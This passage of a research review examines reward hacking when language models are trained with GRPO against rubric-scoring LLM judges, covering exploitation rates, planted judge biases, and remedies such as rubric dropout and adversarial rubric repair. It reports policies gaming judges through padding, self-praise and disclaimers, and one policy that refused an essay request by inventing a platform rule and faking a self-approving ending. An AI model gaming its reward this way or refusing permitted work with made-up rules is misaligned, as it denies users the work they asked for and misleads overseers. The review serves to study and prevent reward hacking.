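The three frontier judges in the second row made few errors, but tended to make them on the same pairs. Adding weaker models made the errors more independent, but the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than those three alone. On a second dataset about the safety of chatbot replies, the frontier models had little advantage over the open ones, and the mixed panel did best, with an accuracy of 71.3% compared to 68.0% for the same three. Whether weaker judges help therefore depends on how much more accurate the stronger ones are, and nobody appears to have measured that difference for readable code.

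Shared errors also limit how well one group of models can check another. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three judges as their reference for measuring reward hacking, which would miss any exploit that also fools all three. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate the judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes. For readability, those labels would have to come from people. People share errors too, but Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item are worth four to six independent ones, about twice the number that the nine models provided.

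## What happens when a model is trained hard against a rubric?

A judge can be accurate on existing outputs and still be a poor source of reward. During training, the policy keeps producing new outputs, and any kind that the judge overrates becomes more common. The experiments that show how severe this problem can become used medical and scientific questions or general instructions, so any conclusions about code and proofs have to be inferred from them.

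### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, worked only with medicine and science. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own weighted rubric. In each domain, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in their training runs.

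A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training. Any difference between the training judge's score and the panel's score therefore comes from the judges, not the rubric. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of marks in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors gave too much credit.

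To measure exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues compared copies of the policy saved every 25 training steps. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is

Σ wₖNₖJₖ / Σ wₖNₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, Nₖ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and Jₖ is 1 if all three panel judges reject it. Suppose the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with a weight of 5. The exploitation rate is then 50%. A criterion that even one panel judge accepts doesn't count as exploited, so the measure is a cautious one.

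| Domain | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off, so undeserved credit must have been accumulating. A rising rate alone would not show this, because it could also mean that the policy had run out of real improvements and the judge's ordinary mistakes made up more of the new credit. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

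The panel may have rejected some of the credit in the strong-judge runs because of ordinary disagreement between judges. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had marked, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts' marks about as well as the panel's members did.

The medical policies also took HealthBench, the set of clinical conversations with physicians' rubrics, on which GPT-4.1 marked their answers:

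| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

After step 200, the training reward of the policy trained with the weak judge kept rising through exploitation, but the policy lost about a fifth of what it had gained on this test. It still scored higher than the original model.

### How the judges gave undeserved credit

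Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases, across the four runs, in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described the error in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The real cases were medical and scientific, so the table uses hypothetical examples for the shop's `order_total` function.

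| Error | Share of cases | What it might look like in code |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The docstring must state the discount and the shipping fee, but it states only the discount |
| Crediting something the answer never states | 34.6% | The docstring must give the limit for free shipping, but the limit appears only in the code |
| Accepting a loose match | 29.4% | A comment must explain `t - 5`, but it says only that the line adjusts the total |

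The judges' most common mistake, accounting for about a third of all cases, was overlooking one part of a compound criterion, even though they were told to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it.

The weak judge made roughly seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The policy produced more and more of the kinds of answers that these judges already scored too generously, and apparently did not need to find an unusual trick.

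### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to tell when the policy had stopped improving. They found a measure, the self-internalization gap, that is computed from the policy's own probabilities.

At each saved checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the policy found each answer with the rubric in the prompt and without it. The gap is

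Δ = average of (log p without the rubric − log p with the rubric),

where log p is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. If this is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to write unprompted what it would write if it could see the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The two peaked within 100 training steps of each other, whereas the training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run. The gap, unlike the training judge's score, could therefore be used to decide when to stop a weak-judge run. The practical benefit was modest, though. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping at the training judge's highest score.

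The same measurements show how much a rubric reveals about the answer. On the medical questions, the original model scored 0.75 with the panel when the rubric was in its prompt, about twice the weak-judge policy's best score of 0.38 without the rubric. Many of these criteria name a fact that the answer should contain, so a model that can read them hardly has to work out what to include. A rubric for readable code would reveal much less about how to solve the task.

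The gap can show that the policy has stopped learning to satisfy the rubric, but not that the rubric's criteria are wrong. With the strong judge, the gap kept moving towards zero until the end of training, even though the medical policy's answers had by then become worse in ways the rubric mostly didn't cover.

### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-model panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original model's. When judging by the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. Excluding prompts with a tie, the panel preferred the trained policy with the rubric but the original model without it on 304 of 432 prompts.

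The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A stronger judge reduced the fall in overall rating but did not prevent it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

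When the judges scored without the rubric, they still had instructions that named the qualities in the table and said a long list with several errors should score lower than a short, accurate answer. The comparison is therefore between a detailed rubric for each question and a short, general one that gives more attention to brevity and accuracy. No physician or scientist took part. Still, factual correctness is essential in medicine, and all three judges separately rated the trained policy lower on it.

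Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is an imbalance in what the rubrics reward. An answer meets a presence-based criterion by including something, such as a named symptom or a suggestion to see a doctor, and an absence-based criterion by avoiding something, such as a false claim. A language model sorted a sample of 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, absence-based criteria carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither description.

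This imbalance is easy to create by accident. Someone who knows the subject can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead, wander or repeat itself. Yes/no marks make the imbalance worse. Suppose a model adds a paragraph that states three facts from the rubric and makes two false claims. The answer gains credit for all three facts, but can lose credit only on the one criterion that forbids errors. If the answer already contained an error, the false claims don't lower the score at all.

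Training changed the answers as one would expect from such a reward. The share of presence-based criteria they met, weighted by importance, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety-disclaimer criteria, which a model can meet with a stock sentence. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

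This evidence is correlational. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same questions through training, answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). Meeting absence-based criteria was almost unrelated to length. But meeting presence-based criteria was unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong, which suggests that errors increased mainly because the answers made more claims. The researchers did not directly test the effect by training a policy on a rubric with a different balance of presence-based and absence-based criteria, and they trained only once in each setting.

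HealthBench provides a rough comparison, because 76.1% of the weight in its rubrics is on presence-based criteria. On its questions, the strong-judge policy's rubric score rose by nearly half, while its overall rating from judges without the rubric fell by only 0.24 points. The small drop fits the explanation, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal when a policy could offset serious failures by meeting easier criteria. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), most existing remedies act during training and don't fix defects in the rubric itself.

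### Planting a known bias

The Scale AI runs had no direct measure of true quality, and their judges probably had several biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the problem easier to study by adding a bias of their own. They model a judge's score as

J = r + B + ε,

where r is the true quality of the output, B is the effect of the judge's biases and ε is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when the average of B rises during training while the average of r stays level or falls.

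Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of tasks, HealthBench and VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions. One judge scored each answer against its rubric, and this clean score stood in for true quality. A second judge checked for a particular feature, which earned the answer a bonus of 0.5. An answer with a clean score of 0.4 and the favored feature would get 0.9 and beat one with a clean score of 0.8 without it. The model was trained with each bonus, and the favored features were specific words, blessing phrases, praise for the answer itself and a fixed format.

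Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The researchers considered it to have started once the biased score had diverged from the clean score and the favored feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

| Tasks | Favored feature | Odds ratio with success | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
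| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking, divides the odds of finding a feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. The odds of finding self-praise were roughly half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the policy took longest to exploit it. Specific words and blessing phrases were about as common in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the policy exploited them early. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature accompanies good work, training reinforces both. The pattern comes from only six runs, but it held when they changed the size of the bonus.

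In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the favored feature rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after hacking began. The exception was the fixed format, which was hard for Qwen3-4B to produce. When the researchers simply asked for each feature, the model produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

Policies that exploited the bonus also lost real ability. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training on the clean score raised this to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which a language model compares answers, showed the decline less consistently. The policy that learned self-praise from VerInstruct scored slightly higher there than the one trained on VerInstruct without a bonus.

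Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for the start of reward hacking in training logs. It receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not which feature earned a bonus. It compares early answers with late ones to form a hypothesis about what the policy is exploiting, then searches for the step at which the change began. In the best configuration, its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed hacking in three of the runs. Every run in this comparison contained hacking, so the comparison can't measure the rate of false alarms.

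The experiment is cleaner than ordinary training in one important respect, but the clean score still comes from a language model. A policy that exploited a bias in that judge would therefore appear to be improving.

### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) ran into that problem with a stronger judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, they asked whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons in words before giving a score. They used general instructions rather than code or proofs.

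They treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores as the gold standard and used them to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Each judge then supplied the reward for training several policies, and GPT-OSS-120B scored the results.

With judges that did not reason, every policy ended up severely hacking its reward. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Adding a rubric for each instruction, written by GPT-OSS-120B itself, didn't prevent it either, although it raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold standard from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect.

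Policies trained with reasoning judges appeared to do much better, because GPT-OSS-120B's scores kept rising along with the training judge's. The scores began to climb rapidly after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues found the reason by reading the answers of a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B.

A user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, claiming that the platform's rules prohibited writing essays. It added a line that made the answer appear to have ended, then wrote that its refusal was correct and well explained. It then made up a rule banning exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers found the same strategy in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected by hand.

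The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. That placed a small model giving refusals above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, and just behind OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, but another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, reached 86.2% there using similar tricks. Policies trained from the other two base models scored lower on Arena-Hard.

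Liu and colleagues rewrote GPT-OSS-120B's instructions several times to describe the trick and warn against it, but the model still failed to detect it. The same model was the strong judge in the Scale AI runs, where it marked specific criteria instead of giving an overall score. That may be harder to manipulate, but Mahmoud and colleagues' results don't show that the judge would resist a policy trained for longer.

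These results also weaken the case for choosing a judge by its accuracy on existing outputs. The 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason agreed with the gold standard slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9), but training against them produced completely different policies, neither of them good. In the reasoning-judge runs, the training reward and the supposedly independent score both rose, so only a person reading the answers could see that anything was wrong.

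### What direct tests on code exist

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on a judge's scores for readable code and then had independent readers measure how much of the gain came from exploiting the judge. Kadam's review describes fixes that satisfied an analyser but not human reviewers. Those fixes, like the empty programs in the early REAL runs, exploited program analysis rather than a judge. Composer 2's habit of reasoning in code comments may be an example of exploiting a judge, but its cause is unknown.

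To judge correctness, *CodeScaler* (2026) replaces tests with a trained reward model that scores code without running it. The paper warns that this makes reward hacking easier. Its method gives a fixed penalty to any response without a properly formed code block, because the reward model might not give such a response a low score.

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) shows why that precaution is sensible. Fetanat reran two existing versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 421 programming problems. One had been trained with GRPO on a judge's verdicts about correctness, and the other on tests. In the original study, under 1% of their answers were invalid Python. In the new run, 67% of the judge-trained model's answers and 63% of the test-trained model's were invalid, mostly because of a misplaced closing bracket.

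The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, approved 61% of the judge-trained model's invalid answers (code that Python can't read) and 83% of its valid ones. Out of 128 attempts at each problem, the judge accepted at least one on 96% of the problems, while the tests accepted at least one on only 28%. The tests were unusually strict, since many problems didn't give the function name that the tests required. That difference therefore overstates the judge's errors, but the strictness of the tests doesn't explain why the judge approved invalid code.

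This result is not evidence of reward hacking, because the test-trained model was damaged too and Fetanat couldn't rule out a fault in loading or running the two models. It shows only that a judge's score can hide a collapse in quality. A syntax check exposed this collapse immediately, but there is no equivalent check for confusing structure.

### What this suggests for code and proofs

The rest is inference from medicine, science and general instructions. A rubric for code could easily develop the same imbalance, because docstrings, comments and error handling are simple to ask for. Suppose the rubric for `order_total` gives presence-based criteria nine tenths of the weight, about the same share as in the Scale AI rubrics:

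| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| A docstring states the pricing rule | 2 |
| Comments explain the calculation | 2 |
| Inputs and output have type annotations | 2 |
| Inputs of the wrong type raise a clear error | 3 |
| No pricing rule appears in more than one place | 1 |

A policy could add all the requested features to the tangled function:

```python
def order_total(p: list[int], m: bool) -> int:
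    """Return the order total, with 10 off for members and
    5 for shipping if the result is below 50."""
    # Check the inputs
    if not isinstance(p, list):
        raise TypeError("p must be a list of prices")
    if not isinstance(m, bool):
        raise TypeError("m must be True or False")
    # Add up the prices
    t = 0
    for i in range(len(p)):
        t = t + p[i]
    # Apply the discount and the shipping fee
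    if m:
        if t - 10 >= 50:
            return t - 10
        else:
            return t - 5
    else:
        if t < 50:
            return t + 5
        return t
```

This version passes the same four tests and scores 0.9. The clear version, which has none of the requested features, scores 0.1. The docstring helps a reader, but the shipping fee now appears in three places instead of two.

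A coding policy may recover from this imbalance more easily than a medical one. After training, the medical policy still met fewer than half of the presence-based criteria, so it could continue to gain reward by adding content. A coding policy could soon learn to write a docstring and annotations every time. Once every output in a group has them, the scores differ only by whether the fee is duplicated, so GRPO would push the policy towards removing the duplication, provided the judge reliably detects it.

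Faults that the rubric doesn't mention are a more lasting problem. Needless abstraction is hard to write a criterion for, because whether an abstraction is needless depends on what the program will need later. A policy could put the discount, the fee and the free-shipping limit into separate classes, with another class to combine them. This code would lose no points under the rubric above, and might even gain some under a criterion such as "each function does one job". That design might suit a large online shop with dozens of pricing rules, but for a small shop with three rules it would add code to read for no benefit.

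Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such habits could develop early. Comments and docstrings often accompany careful work, and any capable model can produce them. Both properties were associated with fast exploitation in those runs. A developer could measure whether comments and docstrings have these properties in a particular policy's outputs during the first steps of training.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, name three forms of exploitation, which they present as their own synthesis of the literature and not as an established finding. Each has a plausible counterpart in code:

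- Verbosity exploitation would be a comment on every line.
- Criterion bleeding, where a policy improves on one criterion at the expense of another, might be splitting a short calculation into so many small functions that nobody can follow it.
- Surface pattern matching would be a docstring that calls the function "modular and easy to maintain".

A false medical claim can earn credit under a rubric, but a program with a wrong calculation will usually fail a test, and a gate can then withhold the quality points. Tests don't check comments or docstrings, so false statements could accumulate there unnoticed. Unnecessary code that never changes a result would also pass.

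A rubric for written proofs can easily require a statement of the strategy, a reason for each step and a clear conclusion. Mang and colleagues' example rubric included such criteria, and their policy's solutions became longer. It is harder to specify which explanations a reader doesn't need, or when dividing a problem into cases hides the idea that unites them. Every added step is also another claim that may be wrong, as in the medical answers.

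The Lean kernel rejects false steps in a formal proof, so padding would take other forms, such as lemmas that only rename existing results or docstrings that repeat the statement below them. A rubric can list some of these forms, and Fu and colleagues' rubric already penalises wrappers and unused helper lemmas. But a policy trained on it could still add a helper lemma that the proof uses once and no other proof will ever need. The judge would then have to guess whether anyone might want that lemma later.

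## What makes a readability reward harder to exploit?

Gates, stronger judges, panels of judges and stopping signals don't change the rubric, so they don't add any criterion it lacks. Other remedies change the rubric, give its writer more information, or replace the judge's opinion with a test of what a later reader can do with the code or proof.

The evidence for these remedies is indirect, because no published experiment seems to have tried any of them on a reward for readable code. Researchers tested the rubric changes by training models on medical, scientific and general questions. The work on code used rubrics to choose between finished patches, and the controlled trial on maintenance studied human programmers.

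### Hiding part of the rubric

Training reinforces a trick that satisfies one criterion because the trick earns credit at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes that credit unreliable. At each step, a program removes a random share of the rubric's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, and computes the reward from the rest, always keeping at least three. All outputs for a prompt are scored on the same shortened rubric so that GRPO can compare them fairly. The judge still marks every criterion in a single call, so the method requires no extra judging.

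A short calculation shows what this does. Suppose an output's lead over its group is the sum of contributions c₁, c₂ and so on, one from each criterion. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability f, the lead has

mean (1 − f) Σcₖ and variance f(1 − f) Σcₖ².

Two outputs might both lead by 4, one through a single criterion and the other by gaining 1 on each of four criteria. With f = 0.5, both leads average 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first output and 1 for the second, so the output that depends on one trick gets a noisier reward. The calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, and Yang, Guo and colleagues offer it as an intuition, not as an established mechanism.

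They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, which averaged nearly 30 criteria each. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the policy's answers to questions from separate benchmarks. Its scores for the largest model were:

| Domain | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
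| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| Science | 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peak scores with and without dropout were much closer together than the later averages. The best version from the science run without dropout scored 67.5%, about ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers can't tell when to stop training.

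The medical gains may be noise. Yang, Guo and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once, but they repeated the run of the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped. The first run raised the late average from 23.2% to 26.2%, the largest medical gain in the paper. The repeat scored 23.1%, no better than training without dropout. The science gains for the largest model are more convincing because they are more than twice as big, but they also come from single runs.

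The benchmark's communication criteria are the closest measure of readability in these experiments. At step 600, the largest medical policy met 35.4% of them without dropout and 35.9% with half the criteria dropped. Its score for taking the patient's context into account rose much more with dropout, from 31.3% to 44.0%.

Dropping 60% of the criteria worked slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. The researchers also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's outputs differed most, but that policy had the lowest late average of all the large medical runs, at 27.0%.

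Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. Suppose a code rubric gives separate points for a docstring, for explanatory comments and for being "well documented". If dropout removes each criterion with probability 0.5, at least one remains 87.5% of the time, so a policy that adds comments usually still earns something. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. In six comparisons with ordinary dropout, it raised the stronger judge's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain came from the repeated medical setting, where the earlier pair of runs had put ordinary dropout ahead, 26.2% to 25.1%.

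Dropout can't fix a badly balanced rubric. The five-criterion rubric for `order_total` scored the padded, tangled function far above the clear one. Dropping two criteria leaves ten possible rubrics, and the tangled function still scores higher under all of them. Four of the ten omit the criterion against duplicated pricing rules. If every output in a group already had the added features, training steps that used those four rubrics would give the policy no signal about duplication.

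### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer could look for such faults before the policy finds them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate the search with several language-model agents:

1. An attacker writes a complete answer that should satisfy every criterion but fail the task, and describes its defect.
2. The judge marks the answer. If it gets full marks, another agent, which can't see the rubric, checks that the defect is real and does substantial harm.
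3. A repair agent revises the rubric.
4. The revision stands only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing agent approves the change.

The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that adds that Paris is in Asia gets full marks, so the revised rubric also checks that claim.

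The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Across nine sets of pairs, the judge preferred the better answer an average of 77.1% of the time with the repaired rubrics, 70.1% with rubrics that a model had written in one attempt, and 74.0% with the best rival method. The repaired rubrics beat the one-attempt rubrics by 12.8 and 8.6 points on the two mathematics sets, but by only 3.4 and 2.7 points on the two coding sets. At least one mathematics set and one coding set define the better answer as the correct one, so these figures don't measure readability.

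When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers, accuracy was 71.7%, little better than with no repair. Repair barely lengthened the rubrics; on one group of tests, the average rose from 4.4 criteria to 4.7.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small policies on 2,000 general queries. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. With Qwen2.5-7B, the best rival's policy won slightly more comparisons on AlpacaEval, a general benchmark with a language model as judge (40.0% against 39.6%). After a correction for answer length, the policy trained with repaired rubrics won more (33.6% against 31.9%). On separate medical conversations, it scored 56.3% for communication quality, up from 52.7% before training, while the rival's policy scored 51.2%.

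The paper calls the length-corrected results "indirect evidence" that its rubrics reduce reward hacking. That description is fair because, unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, the researchers didn't count how often the training judge gave undeserved credit. In the main experiments, the same model also served as attacker, defect checker, repairer and reviewer, so a fault it doesn't recognise could survive every round.

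For readable code, the method would need to change what counts as an attack. Currently, an attack counts only if the bad answer gets full marks. The padded, tangled `order_total` loses a point for duplication, so it wouldn't trigger a repair, even though it outscores the clear function. Since GRPO compares outputs with one another, a better test would look for a worse program that outscores a better one.

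The definition of a defect is also too narrow. A version of the function split into needless classes could get full marks, but the agent that checks defects is instructed to accept valid alternatives and look for substantial harm to the task. It might reasonably decide that the extra classes do no such harm, leaving the rubric unchanged.

### Adding criteria during training

Some bad behaviors appear only once training has begun. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's outputs to find them. For each prompt at each training step, the method pairs eight outputs from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. A language model, o3-mini, reads each pair and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. It then merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria. The judge scores the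 policy's outputs on both the original and the new criteria.

The paper justifies this with a bound on how wrong an update can be. Suppose the true quality of an output is a weighted sum over many criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them. Then

‖update under true quality − update under the rubric‖ ≤ S × (total absolute weight of the missing criteria),

where S depends on how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. If the missing criteria have a total weight of 4 and a comparison uncovers one with a weight of 3, the bound shrinks by three quarters. This assumes that the new criterion is part of what people want, that it has the right weight and that the judge marks it correctly. Nothing in the procedure guarantees any of these.

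The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, once on general questions and once on expert science questions, using rubrics written by people. Results on AlpacaEval for the general policies show both the promise of the method and a problem:

| Criteria used in training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% |
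| With a fixed list of general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| With criteria drawn from single outputs | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| With comparisons against the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| With comparisons against the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Training on the human-written rubric raised the win rate by 16.4 points, but correcting for length removed the whole gain. Adding criteria from comparisons restored a gain of two or three points. A fixed list of general requirements did almost as well on the corrected measure, without extra model calls during training. The differences on the science questions were small. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 36.2% with the human-written rubric and 38.1% with comparisons against the previous step.

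Rezaei and colleagues ask the model that writes criteria to look for signs of reward hacking, and some of the criteria it adds seem well chosen. One requires an answer to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", which would penalise the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues later saw in medical answers. But another, apparently for a question about neurons, requires well-defined sections, subheadings or bullet points. A policy can meet that criterion without explaining anything better, so a method designed to catch reward hacking can also add criteria that are easy to exploit.

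In code, comparing the padded `order_total` with the clear one could produce the criterion that each pricing rule should appear in one place. But the method can find only differences between the outputs it compares, so it would miss a duplicated fee if both versions of the policy included it. A pattern that grows slowly over hundreds of steps should be easier to detect by comparing against the original model than against the previous step, although the two versions of the method performed about equally well here. A human-written reference program might expose faults that all the policy's versions share, but using one would also reward code for resembling it.

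### Writing criteria after reading the project

A judge that sees only a patch can't tell whether the project already has a function for the same job. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), as in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics*, an agent (here Claude Sonnet 4.5) explores the project before writing the rubric, so the criteria can account for existing functions. GPT-5 then grades each patch using only the task description, the criteria and the patch, without running any code.

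The criteria fall into four groups:

- the edits are small, local and sufficient
- the patch does what the task asked
- it doesn't weaken tests, rename things on a large scale or take other shortcuts
- it should behave properly when it runs

A model writes more specific rubric criteria when it has access to the project. For one task, a model given only the task description wrote a criterion that required a change to "the kbd role implementation file". When the model had access to the project, its criterion named the class to change, `KeyboardTransform`, and the file, `transforms.py`. A judge can check the second criterion with much less guesswork.

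The researchers used the scores to pick one of 16 patches for each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They didn't train a policy on them. The percentage of bugs fixed, according to the benchmark's tests, was:

| How the patch was chosen | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| A judge's overall estimate of correctness | 37.1% | 50.2% |
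| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Rubric written after reading the project | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Removing the rubric writer's access to the project lowered results by 4.0 points on the first model's patches and 1.4 points on the second's. Reading the project therefore helped, though on the second model's patches most of the improvement over a random choice remained without it.

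These results concern correctness. To see whether the rubrics detected anything else, Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubrics. GPT-5 classified the failed criteria, using the reference patch and tests as a guide, and judged 54% of them useful. It judged the rest to be of little use, and many of those demanded a particular solution or repeated another criterion. The team's blog post, *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), concludes that when the rubrics disagree with the tests, "they're often right". But a language model, rather than maintainers, classified the criteria.

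The useful objections were most often about bugs that the tests had missed. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user saved a figure containing a smaller inset plot. The patch stopped the crash and passed the tests by returning an empty box instead of the inset's real position, but the saved figure no longer left proper room for the inset. Better tests would have caught this correctness bug.

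Some categories do relate to maintenance. GPT-5 could mark a criterion as useful for catching unrelated changes or a fix in the wrong part of the program. But the classification defined criteria about pure style as "low-utility", so the study can't show whether the rubrics identify readable code. Criteria about the size and location of edits could also be too strict. The human-written patches that the projects had accepted averaged 0.82, and they tended to lose points for changes in places that the rubric didn't include.

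The method's main advantage for a readability reward would be criteria that padding can't satisfy. For example, if the shop's project already keeps its shipping fee in a settings file, the rubric could require `order_total` to read the fee from there, and adding a docstring wouldn't earn that point. But this criterion would unfairly penalise a programmer who had a good reason to move the setting, so someone would need to review the rubric before training.

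Hiding the agent's own account of its work also prevents that account from swaying the judge. Raghavendra and colleagues hid it for this reason, because earlier research had found that such accounts could sway judges. A readability judge can't be protected from misleading comments in the same way, because it has to read them.

The cost is low enough for training. Writing a rubric cost about $0.245 per task, and grading a patch cost about $0.003. At those prices, 16 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks would cost roughly $2,900, most of it for writing rubrics, which later passes could reuse. The blog post names training as a next step, and the paper lists reward hacking among the problems training would raise.

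### Seeing whether someone else can change the code

All these methods still depend on a judge's opinion of the finished output. A more direct way to test maintainability is to give the code to someone else, ask them to change it, and record how long the change takes and whether the changed code works.

*Echoes of AI* (2025) reports a controlled trial of this kind with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned the resulting programs to new participants, who developed them further without AI. The researchers found no systematic difference in how easily people could work with the two kinds of code.

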